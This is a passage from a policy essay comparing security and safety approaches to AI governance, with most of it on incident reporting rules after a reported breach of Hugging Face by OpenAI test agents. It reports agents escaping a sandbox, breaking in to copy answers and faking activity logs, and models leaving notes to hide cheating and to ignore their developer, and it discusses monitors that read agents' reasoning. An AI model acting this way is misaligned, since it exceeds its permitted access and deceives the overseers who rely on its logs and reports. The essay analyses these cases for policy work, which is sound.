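|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0.5 | None |
| Break in and copy the answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | Serious |
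| Break in and destroy the company's data | 0 | 0 | Worst |

An intruder who wanted to do damage would pick the last row under either scoring rule. An agent that maximises its score would break in and copy the answer under the first rule, but stop under the second. Cox's attacker-defender game therefore suits this case better than the minimax rule. Unlike a defence ministry, a developer can also change what its opponent is trying to achieve.

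That advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Models don't calculate expected scores so precisely, and an agent may be wrong about how the developer scores it, as OpenAI's agents were. If the agent in this example believed its chance of success was 60%, it would still break in. Awarding 0.5 for stopping also encourages agents to give up on difficult tasks that they could have solved 40% of the time.

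Intent becomes important if a model hides what it is doing, and some evidence suggests that models do. Fried and Sabin describe OpenAI models that left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating, and one unreleased model that wrote notes telling itself to ignore messages from its developer. On its research blog, Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to influence an evaluation. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* had already treated catastrophic harm caused largely by a model's own actions as a separate category, called *sabotage risk*. Concealment can make a model an adversary in practice, whatever is going on inside it, because the developer can no longer trust its good behaviour in a test.

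The agents in the Hugging Face breach were fairly open by comparison. They wrote about their plans in their reasoning, and one called its own actions "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company improved that system with the benefit of hindsight, so the estimate is probably optimistic. It is also a guide to future cases only if the next agents write down their plans.

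## Who should be told when something goes wrong?

Safety engineers generally want news of a failure to reach everyone who might repeat it, but security specialists generally want it to reach only the people who can fix the weakness, at least until they have fixed it. Both approaches have a long history outside AI, and the new rules on AI incidents include elements of each.

### Confidential reports in aviation

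On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then set up a reporting system for near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over the reports. The system works like this:

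1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what nearly went wrong.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. They remove the names and send back the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who keeps it as proof of having reported.
4. They warn the FAA about urgent hazards and add anonymised reports to a public database.

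In return, the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it usually waives the penalty for an honest mistake that the pilot reported within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It looks for causes rather than someone to blame, publishes its findings and recommends changes. People suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts.

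The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, credits much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of accidents and incidents. Fatal crashes of US airliners became very rare, but engines, cockpit warning systems and training improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting. Reports also achieve little unless somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched records from roughly the previous three years and found more than 15,000 occasions when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there.

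### Limited circulation in security

Security researchers mostly use *coordinated disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and the details become public once users have had a chance to install the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes even if there is no fix.

The deadline for public disclosure exists because some companies ignored private warnings. Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that public disclosure made a software maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Delaying disclosure protects users while the company prepares a fix, and the prospect of publicity gives the company a reason to release it promptly.

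Other security reports go to an agency that may never publish them. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure in the United States to report serious cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours, and will exempt those reports from public records requests. There are no results to judge yet. Poireault (2026) reported in September that important details of the rules were still uncertain, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years after the law passed.

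AI companies also exchange information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is unclear how much they have used it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this continuing exchange from an incident report, a formal notice to a government body. A company can file such a notice without any other developer learning from it.

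The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a good argument against hoarding software flaws. The US National Security Agency had reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years to use it for spying. Thieves obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it, Microsoft released a fix in March, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry worm used the tool to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals. But the attack also supports delayed disclosure, because publishing a working attack tool did enormous harm even after a fix existed.

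### The current rules for AI

The rules below differ most on whether an event has to cause harm before anybody must report it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) | US key practices (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | The Act is binding and the code is voluntary | Voluntary |
| What counts | Injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits |
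| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | None that binds |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | NIST, the NSA and CISA, as well as affected parties |
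| Near misses | Not covered, apart from some deception | Not covered, apart from some deception | The code asks for near-miss data connected with a serious incident | Covered |
| What is published | A yearly summary without names, first due on 1 January 2027 | Yearly reports from 2028 | No routine publication of incident reports | Developers decide |

California's threshold is high. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53 (2025), catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only category that requires no actual harm is deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

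A report to California must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to explain the cause, which is what other developers would most want to know. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. Legislators may see them, but CalMatters (2025) points out that their copies may omit whatever a company calls a trade secret. The yearly summary has to be anonymous, and since only a few companies train models this large, an informative summary will be hard to write without revealing which company it describes.

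New York's original bill defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of serious harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, uses California's definition but keeps a much shorter deadline. Lawyers and analysts describe the start of that deadline differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) refers to a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), starts the deadline when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The second trigger is weaker because a company can delay making that determination. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating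 the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets a deadline for reporting each kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also asks for a root cause analysis.

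The US federal government has no equivalent law. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Several days later it asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The voluntary practices came out the next day. Hoefer notes that the task force's scope is broader than the practices', since it includes attacks on models and jailbreaks as well as agents that break their limits.

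Reporting to a defence official has some advantages, because the defence department can protect classified details and respond if a foreign government turns out to be behind an incident. But the department also buys AI and has its own reasons to keep its suppliers' weaknesses quiet. The FAA found that people who report incidents care a great deal about who receives their reports. AI companies might worry less about telling a defence official than about telling a prosecutor, but other developers might worry that they will never hear what the official learns.

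NIST has been working on definitions too. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed treating attacks on AI systems as one category and harm from misuse or malfunction as another, with separate guidance for each. These categories are based on what needs protection, so a criminal's misuse of a model falls into the same category as an accidental malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still lists sharing information about incidents as future work.

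### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

California officials decided that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Most of the definition clearly doesn't fit, because the breach injured nobody and caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage. The part about deception is harder to rule out, because Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Officials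 would still have had to decide whether the faked logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They could reasonably have decided that the logs didn't, but the wording of the law also allowed them to decide that they did.

The office added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible for attacks on AI companies, but in this case an AI company's own models carried out the attack.

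State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. He is probably right, since SB 1047 covered models that acted without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, if they increased the risk of serious harm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

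The answer would have been the same under New York's law as under California's, had New York's been in force. Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had to send a first report within five days of connecting the break-in to its test, which means by about 25 July. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but it is less certain that the AI Act required it to, because the Act doesn't apply to testing a model before it reaches the market. That exemption could cover the unreleased model, but it less clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the US practices, which the agencies published three months too late for this case, the breach would count as a control incident, and OpenAI would tell the government, Hugging Face and the public.

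A lower threshold in California wouldn't have made OpenAI announce the breach sooner, since the company announced it within days of finding out. Near-miss reporting might have helped more. An agent tried to get online on 8 May, and others succeeded about six weeks before the break-in. If the team that noticed had had to write a report, somebody might have connected it with the alert in June. That would have required the team to recognise the event as a near miss and somebody to read the report.

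### GovAI's recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, uses the Hugging Face breach to show what the current rules miss. It recommends that governments:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
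4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that reward candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

Most of this comes from the safety tradition, but tracing agents and preserving evidence are familiar to anyone who investigates cyberattacks. With better tracing, Hugging Face would have known sooner whose agents had broken in. The faked logs are also a good reason to follow Nadella's advice to keep records out of agents' reach.

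The breach also shows why the investigation should be independent. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done only between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. Their report was useful, but they couldn't investigate the managers' decisions as the National Transportation Safety Board would after a crash. A regulator with the power to demand records wouldn't have needed to accept those terms.

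Near misses would take the most work of any item on the list. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and agents push against a limit in one of every 10,000. That one company would have 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year. NASA's system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from the whole of US aviation, so handling that many is possible, but most of the reports would be repetitive. Regulators would need to define a near miss in a way that limits reports to those worth reading.

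*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and considers how to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. For example, a government could require reports of serious incidents and make reports of smaller ones voluntary. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also recommend a mixture, including reports from the public.

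### Candour and liability

A candid report explains what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer points out that this information helps people trying to prevent the next incident, but also anyone suing or prosecuting the company. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Both responses were reasonable, but another company might write less down after seeing them.

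A *safe harbour* is a legal protection for people or companies that meet certain conditions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a safe harbour to protect developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. If the scheme is voluntary, developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

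Advocates of a safe harbour often cite aviation, where the protection is narrow. The FAA forgives a pilot for an honest mistake, but the airline still has to compensate passengers for a crash. A similar rule for AI would protect the engineer who reported a problem, and perhaps keep the report out of court, but leave the company liable for any damage. If reporting a problem freed the company from all liability, the victims would have to bear their own losses.

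Managers may not want to report an incident, so it is important to protect employees who do. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists as a difference from New York's law. OpenAI's procedure lets any employee flag a suspected incident and appeal to senior leaders if somebody overrules them, but the decision stays inside the company.

### The case for secrecy

There are better reasons for secrecy than companies' wish to avoid embarrassment. An incident report may describe a flaw that other organisations haven't fixed and that attackers could exploit. AI agents can read public reports too. Some of OpenAI's agents changed their behaviour because of something they had read online about their test, so future agents could learn from a detailed public account of how earlier ones escaped. A confidential channel may also produce franker reports, as it did in aviation.

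The case for waiting to disclose a software flaw until it is fixed depends on how likely attackers are to find it themselves. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same faulty program and the maker needs 90 days to fix it. If everyone keeps the flaw secret but attackers find it anyway, they break into 100 organisations. If someone publishes the details at once, attackers learn of the flaw, but the warning helps most organisations protect themselves, and attackers break into only 40. If q is the probability that attackers find the flaw within the 90 days, the expected number of break-ins is 100q with secrecy and 40 with publication, so secrecy is better when q is below 40%.

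The available estimates of q are far lower. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders find about 6% of secretly held flaws in a year, while Herr, Schneier and Morris put the rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. Over 90 days, these figures work out to about 1.5% to 5%, so secrecy in the example would lead to two to five expected break-ins instead of 40.

However, both estimates date from when people did most of the searching. Models can now find thousands of flaws, and attackers can download some of those models. This probably makes rediscovery more common, though nobody has a good measurement of how much. The more likely attackers are to find the same flaw, the less there is to gain by keeping it secret.

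This reasoning also applies only to flaws that somebody can fix. A software maker can fix a vulnerability within 90 days, but a developer may not know how to remove a model's tendency to cheat on impossible tasks, so waiting for a fix could postpone disclosure indefinitely. Telling other developers about that tendency gives attackers little help, and neither does sharing many organisational lessons, such as OpenAI's discovery that one team hadn't known what another had seen.

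### Speed and accuracy

Security proposals tend to have the shortest reporting deadlines. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would give developers at most 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm. The proposal also borrows from safety engineering by having developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that case, which would include many near misses. But a developer wouldn't have to write a case for an unreleased model, such as one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

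Early reports are often incomplete. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it knew that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions, but not that the attacker came from OpenAI. A report within 72 hours could have helped other companies look for similar activity, but it would not have explained why the agents broke in.

Aviation investigators publish a preliminary report within about a month and a final one much later. The EU code similarly provides for updates. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to, so California may receive only the early version.

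OpenAI's voluntary deadlines fall in between. Fried and Sabin report that the company plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a small investigation within 12. Complicated cases, which usually involve third parties, will take longer. OpenAI may announce an incident before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons.

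None of these deadlines starts until somebody notices the incident. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and then told them within about two weeks. A 72-hour rule would have shortened only the second delay, and better monitoring would have saved much more time.

### Warning the victims

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model. The developer reports to a state office or, if lives are in danger, to a suitable authority such as the police. Data breach laws don't require the developer to notify the organisation either, since they put the duty to notify on the company that lost the data, and that company may not know who took it.

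The federal practices are better here because they include coordination with affected parties. Neither tradition gives much reason to object to warning the victim promptly and privately. The victim needs the information to secure its systems and has a strong reason to keep the details from attackers. Publication can wait until the victim has finished securing them, which fairly justifies OpenAI's slower track as long as the company tells the victim at once.

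Companies may still hesitate to warn victims, because a victim who knows which company was involved could sue it. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company hadn't disclosed. Voluntary disclosure isn't enough if developers can wait for journalists to find such cases.

### Reporting on open models

Most of these rules assume that the developer can see what its model does, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't. New York's governor recognised the problem in her memo. A developer that reports an incident involving a model somebody else has modified may explain the limits of what it knows. This is fair to the developer, but the state could learn very little from the report.

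Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend collecting reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that train, host or adapt a model. Aviation already works this way, with aircraft makers, airlines, mechanics and controllers all reporting problems. Matias and Zhang also object to rules based on training computation, and would rather base them on how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. For comparison, DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the computation that would bring a model under SB 53.

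Members of the public, including people harmed by open models, can report incidents through California's online portal. But the state is required to review only the reports from developers, and may choose whether to review those from the public. For open models, this gives priority to reports from developers, who are the least likely to know what happened.

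## What causes the disagreements?

Security studies and safety engineering usually lead to different advice on chips, open release, testing and incident reporting, but the advice partly overlaps in each area.

| Policy area | Security lens | Safety lens | Where they conflict | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Deny advanced chips to rivals | Use training computation to decide who must test and report | Outpacing rivals or slowing down | Know who runs very large clusters |
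| Open release | Keep dangerous models from hostile users | Keep faulty models recallable, but let outsiders inspect them | Who may have the weights | Test before publishing |
| Testing | Find the worst an attacker could do | Measure how often the model fails in a stated use | Who may see the evidence | Set thresholds in advance |
| Incident reporting | Tell those who can fix the weakness | Tell everyone who might repeat the failure | How soon and how widely to publish | Warn the victim at once |

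*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a guide for scoring AI policies, sorts some of these areas similarly. It counts export controls towards a national security score, and testing and incident reporting towards a separate score for "Safety & Security".

People commonly offer five explanations for why security analysts and safety engineers disagree. Disputes within each tradition are a good test of these explanations, because if a difference in some belief causes the disagreement, people who share that belief should mostly agree with one another.

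### The cause of harm

The disagreements may arise because security analysts blame hostile people for harm, while safety engineers blame faulty systems. A commentary for the think tank ORF Middle East makes roughly this distinction, between threats from outside a system and flaws within it. If this is the main cause, people who agree about where harm comes from should recommend the same remedies.

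This explanation best fits the disagreement about testing. People worried about criminals using a model want to know the most it can do, while those worried about mistakes in a clinic want to know how often it fails.

People who worry about the same kind of threat can still disagree about policy. Some want to deny China American chips and others want China to depend on them, though both sides assume a hostile rival. Safety specialists who worry about unintended failure are also divided. Khlaaf and West criticise Task Force Lima, a US defence department group that studied military uses of general-purpose models, for choosing capability evaluations over the military's established safety procedures, but many AI safety researchers consider such evaluations essential.

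### What needs protection

Security scholars often care about a state's position relative to its rivals, whereas safety engineers care about the public's absolute risk. We should therefore expect them to disagree about any measure that makes a state and its rival both safer or both weaker. Computing power is the clearest case, because denying a rival chips improves a state's relative position even if it doesn't make anyone's AI less likely to fail.

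However, a measure aimed at a rival can also protect everyone. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) give the example of a government that makes AI companies guard their model weights so that China can't copy them. The same precautions would also keep the weights from terrorists. They also point out that the United States ended its biological weapons programme to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, which lowered the risk for other countries too.

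One person can also hold both concerns. Starr helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and defended its use, but still wanted strict limits on the risk to each person from nuclear power. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations cared too much about preserving the regime and too little about individuals. They infer that arms-race arguments bring an autocratic standard into AI policy. That inference is too strong, because by their own account Starr expected democracies to weigh both kinds of risk.

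Governments may also use the same word for different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China, which they date to 2023–2025. They linked terms that appeared near each other more often than chance would predict, then looked for the best-connected terms and those most closely linked to "safety".

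| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment, notified body (an approved inspector) | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" | Health | Robustness | Stability |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", and argue that governments can agree on principles and still fail to coordinate because they aren't governing the same thing.

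The European result is based on plenty of text, since "health" occurs 83 times, but the American result is much weaker. The method slides a window 15 terms wide along the text, so a word that occurs once falls within 15 windows. "Robustness" falls within exactly 15, so the main evidence for what safety means in the American texts is a single use of that word. "Finance" occurs six times, and it may rank highly only because officials tend to list it beside education and employment. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. Chinese has one word for both safety and security, so a merged term would appear in the Chinese texts whatever the government thinks.

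The general idea is still plausible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends clarifying terms so that different communities have enough common ground to discuss "AI security". If Guo and Zhang are right, clearer terms would help officials notice that their goals differ but wouldn't resolve the difference.

### The uses of information

Safety engineers share detailed accounts of failures so that others can learn to avoid them, but security analysts worry that the same details may help opponents cause harm. This difference is likely to cause the most disagreement over incident reports and test evidence, and much less over facts that are useless to an attacker.

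In incident reporting, for example, few people in either tradition object to warning a victim privately, but the two traditions disagree about publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed. Similarly, in nuclear cooperation, American officials could talk openly about the existence of coded locks on nuclear weapons but wouldn't share their design.

One explanation is that people disagree about what a particular fact would give away and to whom. This is more accurate than equating security with secrecy and safety with openness, since aviation's public safety reports are anonymous and Google's Project Zero, a security team, eventually publishes even unfixed flaws. It also accounts for some of the splits inside each tradition, which makes it the most successful of the five explanations. It doesn't account for all secrecy, though. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to keep information from competitors,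 and neither tradition offers much guidance on protecting a company's market position.

### Forecasts

People who expect AI to become extremely powerful within a few years might favour restrictions, while those who expect slower change might prefer to adapt. The dispute over open release partly fits this pattern. Amodei fears sudden biological dangers, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change and rely more on resilience.

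Security specialists also disagree because their forecasts differ. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that alarm about AI in cyber security began early and turned into hyperbole. It suggests treating AI as less of a security emergency and examining concrete scenarios instead.

But people with similar forecasts can give opposite advice. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes competing stories about AI that shape how people want to govern it. Believers in existential risk emphasise catastrophe, while accelerationists want to unleash a transformative technology. Both groups expect AI to be enormously powerful, so their disagreement must have another source, such as how likely they think people are to keep control. Advice can also stay the same when a forecast changes, as Kapoor and Narayanan's support for resilience did in 2026.

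### Clients, budgets and careers

Advisers may also recommend what suits the people who pay them. *No such thing as a free donation*, by Egeland and Pelopidas, uses interviews and funding records to trace links from foreign policy think tanks to nuclear contractors and to governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. In *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of defence funding, quotes their conclusion that scholars, journalists and the public should be more alert to such conflicts. A financial link alone doesn't show whether the funding influenced the analysts or the funder sought out analysts who already agreed.

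Public bodies may disagree about AI policy partly because they have different mandates. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the language of 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, 10.7% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.3% concerned regulation. In Biden's executive order, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. We would expect this difference if mandates shape advice, but the two documents also come from different years and administrations. A document's subject matters too. Militarisation accounted for 43.7% of the coded passages in a paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which has no military mandate.

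Money seems to matter most in the disputes over chips, where Nvidia argues for sales, and over incident reports, which can expose a company to lawsuits. But OpenAI and Anthropic both make their money from closed models, and only OpenAI signed the industry letter defending open weights. The Commerce Department and the National Security Council also serve the same president, yet they reportedly fought over the November chip rule.

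This explanation is also too easy to apply. Anthropic's support for chip controls could reflect a wish to hold back Chinese competitors, but if it had opposed the controls, critics could have pointed to its investors' interest in selling chips. A motive is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is wrong.

### Securitisation

*Securitisation* theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, describes how calling something a security problem can change how officials may handle it. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that people would otherwise resist. The theory concerns how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not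 it is one.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts American export controls on chips and visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as successful securitisation, because a sense of rivalry with China had already made the audience receptive. The November 2026 chip rule is a mild example of an exceptional measure, since it took effect before the public could comment.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two kinds of security language. Threat-based language identifies an enemy and is used to justify extraordinary action. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm and is used to justify precautions, such as safety margins, within ordinary regulation. Risk-based language is close to the safety lens, so a government can treat AI as a security matter and still use methods from safety engineering. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend this language as more sustainable and better for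 cooperation. They may be right, but a study of how officials talk can't show which policies work.

Security arguments can also treat humanity, instead of a single state, as the thing under threat, which theorists call *macrosecuritisation*. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) discusses Nathan Sears, who applied the theory to threats to humanity and hoped it would help governments take them seriously. Sears also found that great powers tend to put their own security first when they see one another as the main danger. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and mentioned no country. Two years later the center's director, Hendrycks, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is about deterrence between rival states. People can evidently move between arguments about humanity's security and arguments about a state's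 security without giving up either.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

The most detailed attack on arms-race language is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Abiri (2025). Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to win an AI race and plan to restore them after winning. One example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 but never became law. Abiri attributes the idea's appeal partly to companies that want fewer rules and partly to *zero-sum bias*, the tendency to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

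The sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- A short burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to affect the race.
- Getting there first adds more security than rushing takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Good rules can also speed things up. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut their authorisation time by 40%, and the median US review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Finally, a country that abandons its rules loses the means to trace faked videos, screen orders for dangerous DNA and test models before release. This makes it easier to attack, and if its rivals abandon their rules too,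 everyone is less secure.

The evidence against a lasting lead is good, and AISI's later estimate that open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months supports it. The evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. The British and American reforms sped up reviews, but a faster review still takes longer than no review. Abiri cites Baidu's chatbot, which waited about six months for a Chinese security assessment, as evidence that China regulates AI too. A delay that long would use up most or all of the lead AISI estimated. Later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, so such a delay isn't inevitable.

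Those who think the rivalry is real have a good reply, and Abiri sets out parts of it. American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and an authoritarian government that got far ahead could use its AI for surveillance or conquest even if American companies had been careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that safety discoveries spread freely, so a leader who slows down to make them also helps rivals who don't slow down.

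Even a short lead can be valuable, as defenders' early access to Mythos Preview showed. A shrinking lead makes it harder to be careful alone. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions, and Hatz describes another race model in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Abiri's evidence that leads are disappearing is therefore also evidence that one country can't safely slow down very much.

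This reply supports chip controls and fast reviews better than it supports abolishing safety rules. Mythos Preview gave defenders time only because Anthropic held it back. A two-week test uses up about 8% of a six-month lead, which seems a reasonable delay for finding out whether a model can help someone make a virus. Even Amodei, whose main fear is an authoritarian victory, wants compulsory tests. Talk of a race hasn't stopped all regulation either, since California and New York both passed their laws in the middle of it.

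### Facts and values

People can agree on a policy's likely effects and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they have different values. Suppose American developers could share with Chinese developers a method for monitoring AI agents. Two advisers agree that sharing it would cut the yearly chance of an accident that harms both countries from 2% to 1%, and would shorten America's lead in AI from six months to four. The adviser who cares most about preventing accidents would share the method, while the one who cares most about the lead wouldn't.

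The disagreement becomes partly factual again if the second adviser wants the lead only because it makes war less likely. The two advisers can then ask how much two months would change the chance of war, though nobody could answer with much confidence. Most of the disputes in the four policy areas are similarly mixed.

| Policy area | What evidence could settle | What would remain a choice |
|---|---|---|
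| Computing power | How much controls slow Chinese developers, and how soon Chinese chips replace American ones | How much extra danger to accept for a lead over a rival |
| Open release | How much open models help attackers, and how quickly defenders catch up | Whether wide access is worth some additional crime |
| Testing | Whether test results predict what happens after release | How much risk is tolerable, and who decides |
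| Incident reporting | How soon attackers find a flaw by themselves, and whether legal protection makes reports franker | How to weigh candour against victims' claims for damages |

Some of this evidence exists but is secret, like much of METR's report on Anthropic. Other evidence goes out of date because attackers adapt and models improve. Governments will often have to act before the facts are in and choose which mistake they would rather make. A minister who delays a harmless model wastes some money and perhaps part of a lead, while one who approves a dangerous model may not be able to take it back. Experts can estimate how likely each mistake is, but the public and its representatives should decide how much worse one is than the other, as Starr said of nuclear power.

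## Can one policy serve both aims?

The main technical proposal for joining safety and security comes from Nancy Leveson, the engineer who treats safety as a property of a whole system, and William Young, then a doctoral student at MIT. In 2014 they argued that accidents and attacks are the same kind of problem, because in both cases a system goes outside limits that somebody should have enforced. Investigators may never learn whether anyone intended a loss. Designers also have far more control over a system's weaknesses than over its potential attackers, so Young and Leveson start with the weaknesses.

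### From losses to causes

They built on *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical instructions for using it. In outline, an analyst does the following:

1. List the losses that nobody would accept, such as deaths.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to those losses.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint, a rule that the system must obey to avoid it.
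4. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back.
5. Work out which commands could break a constraint.
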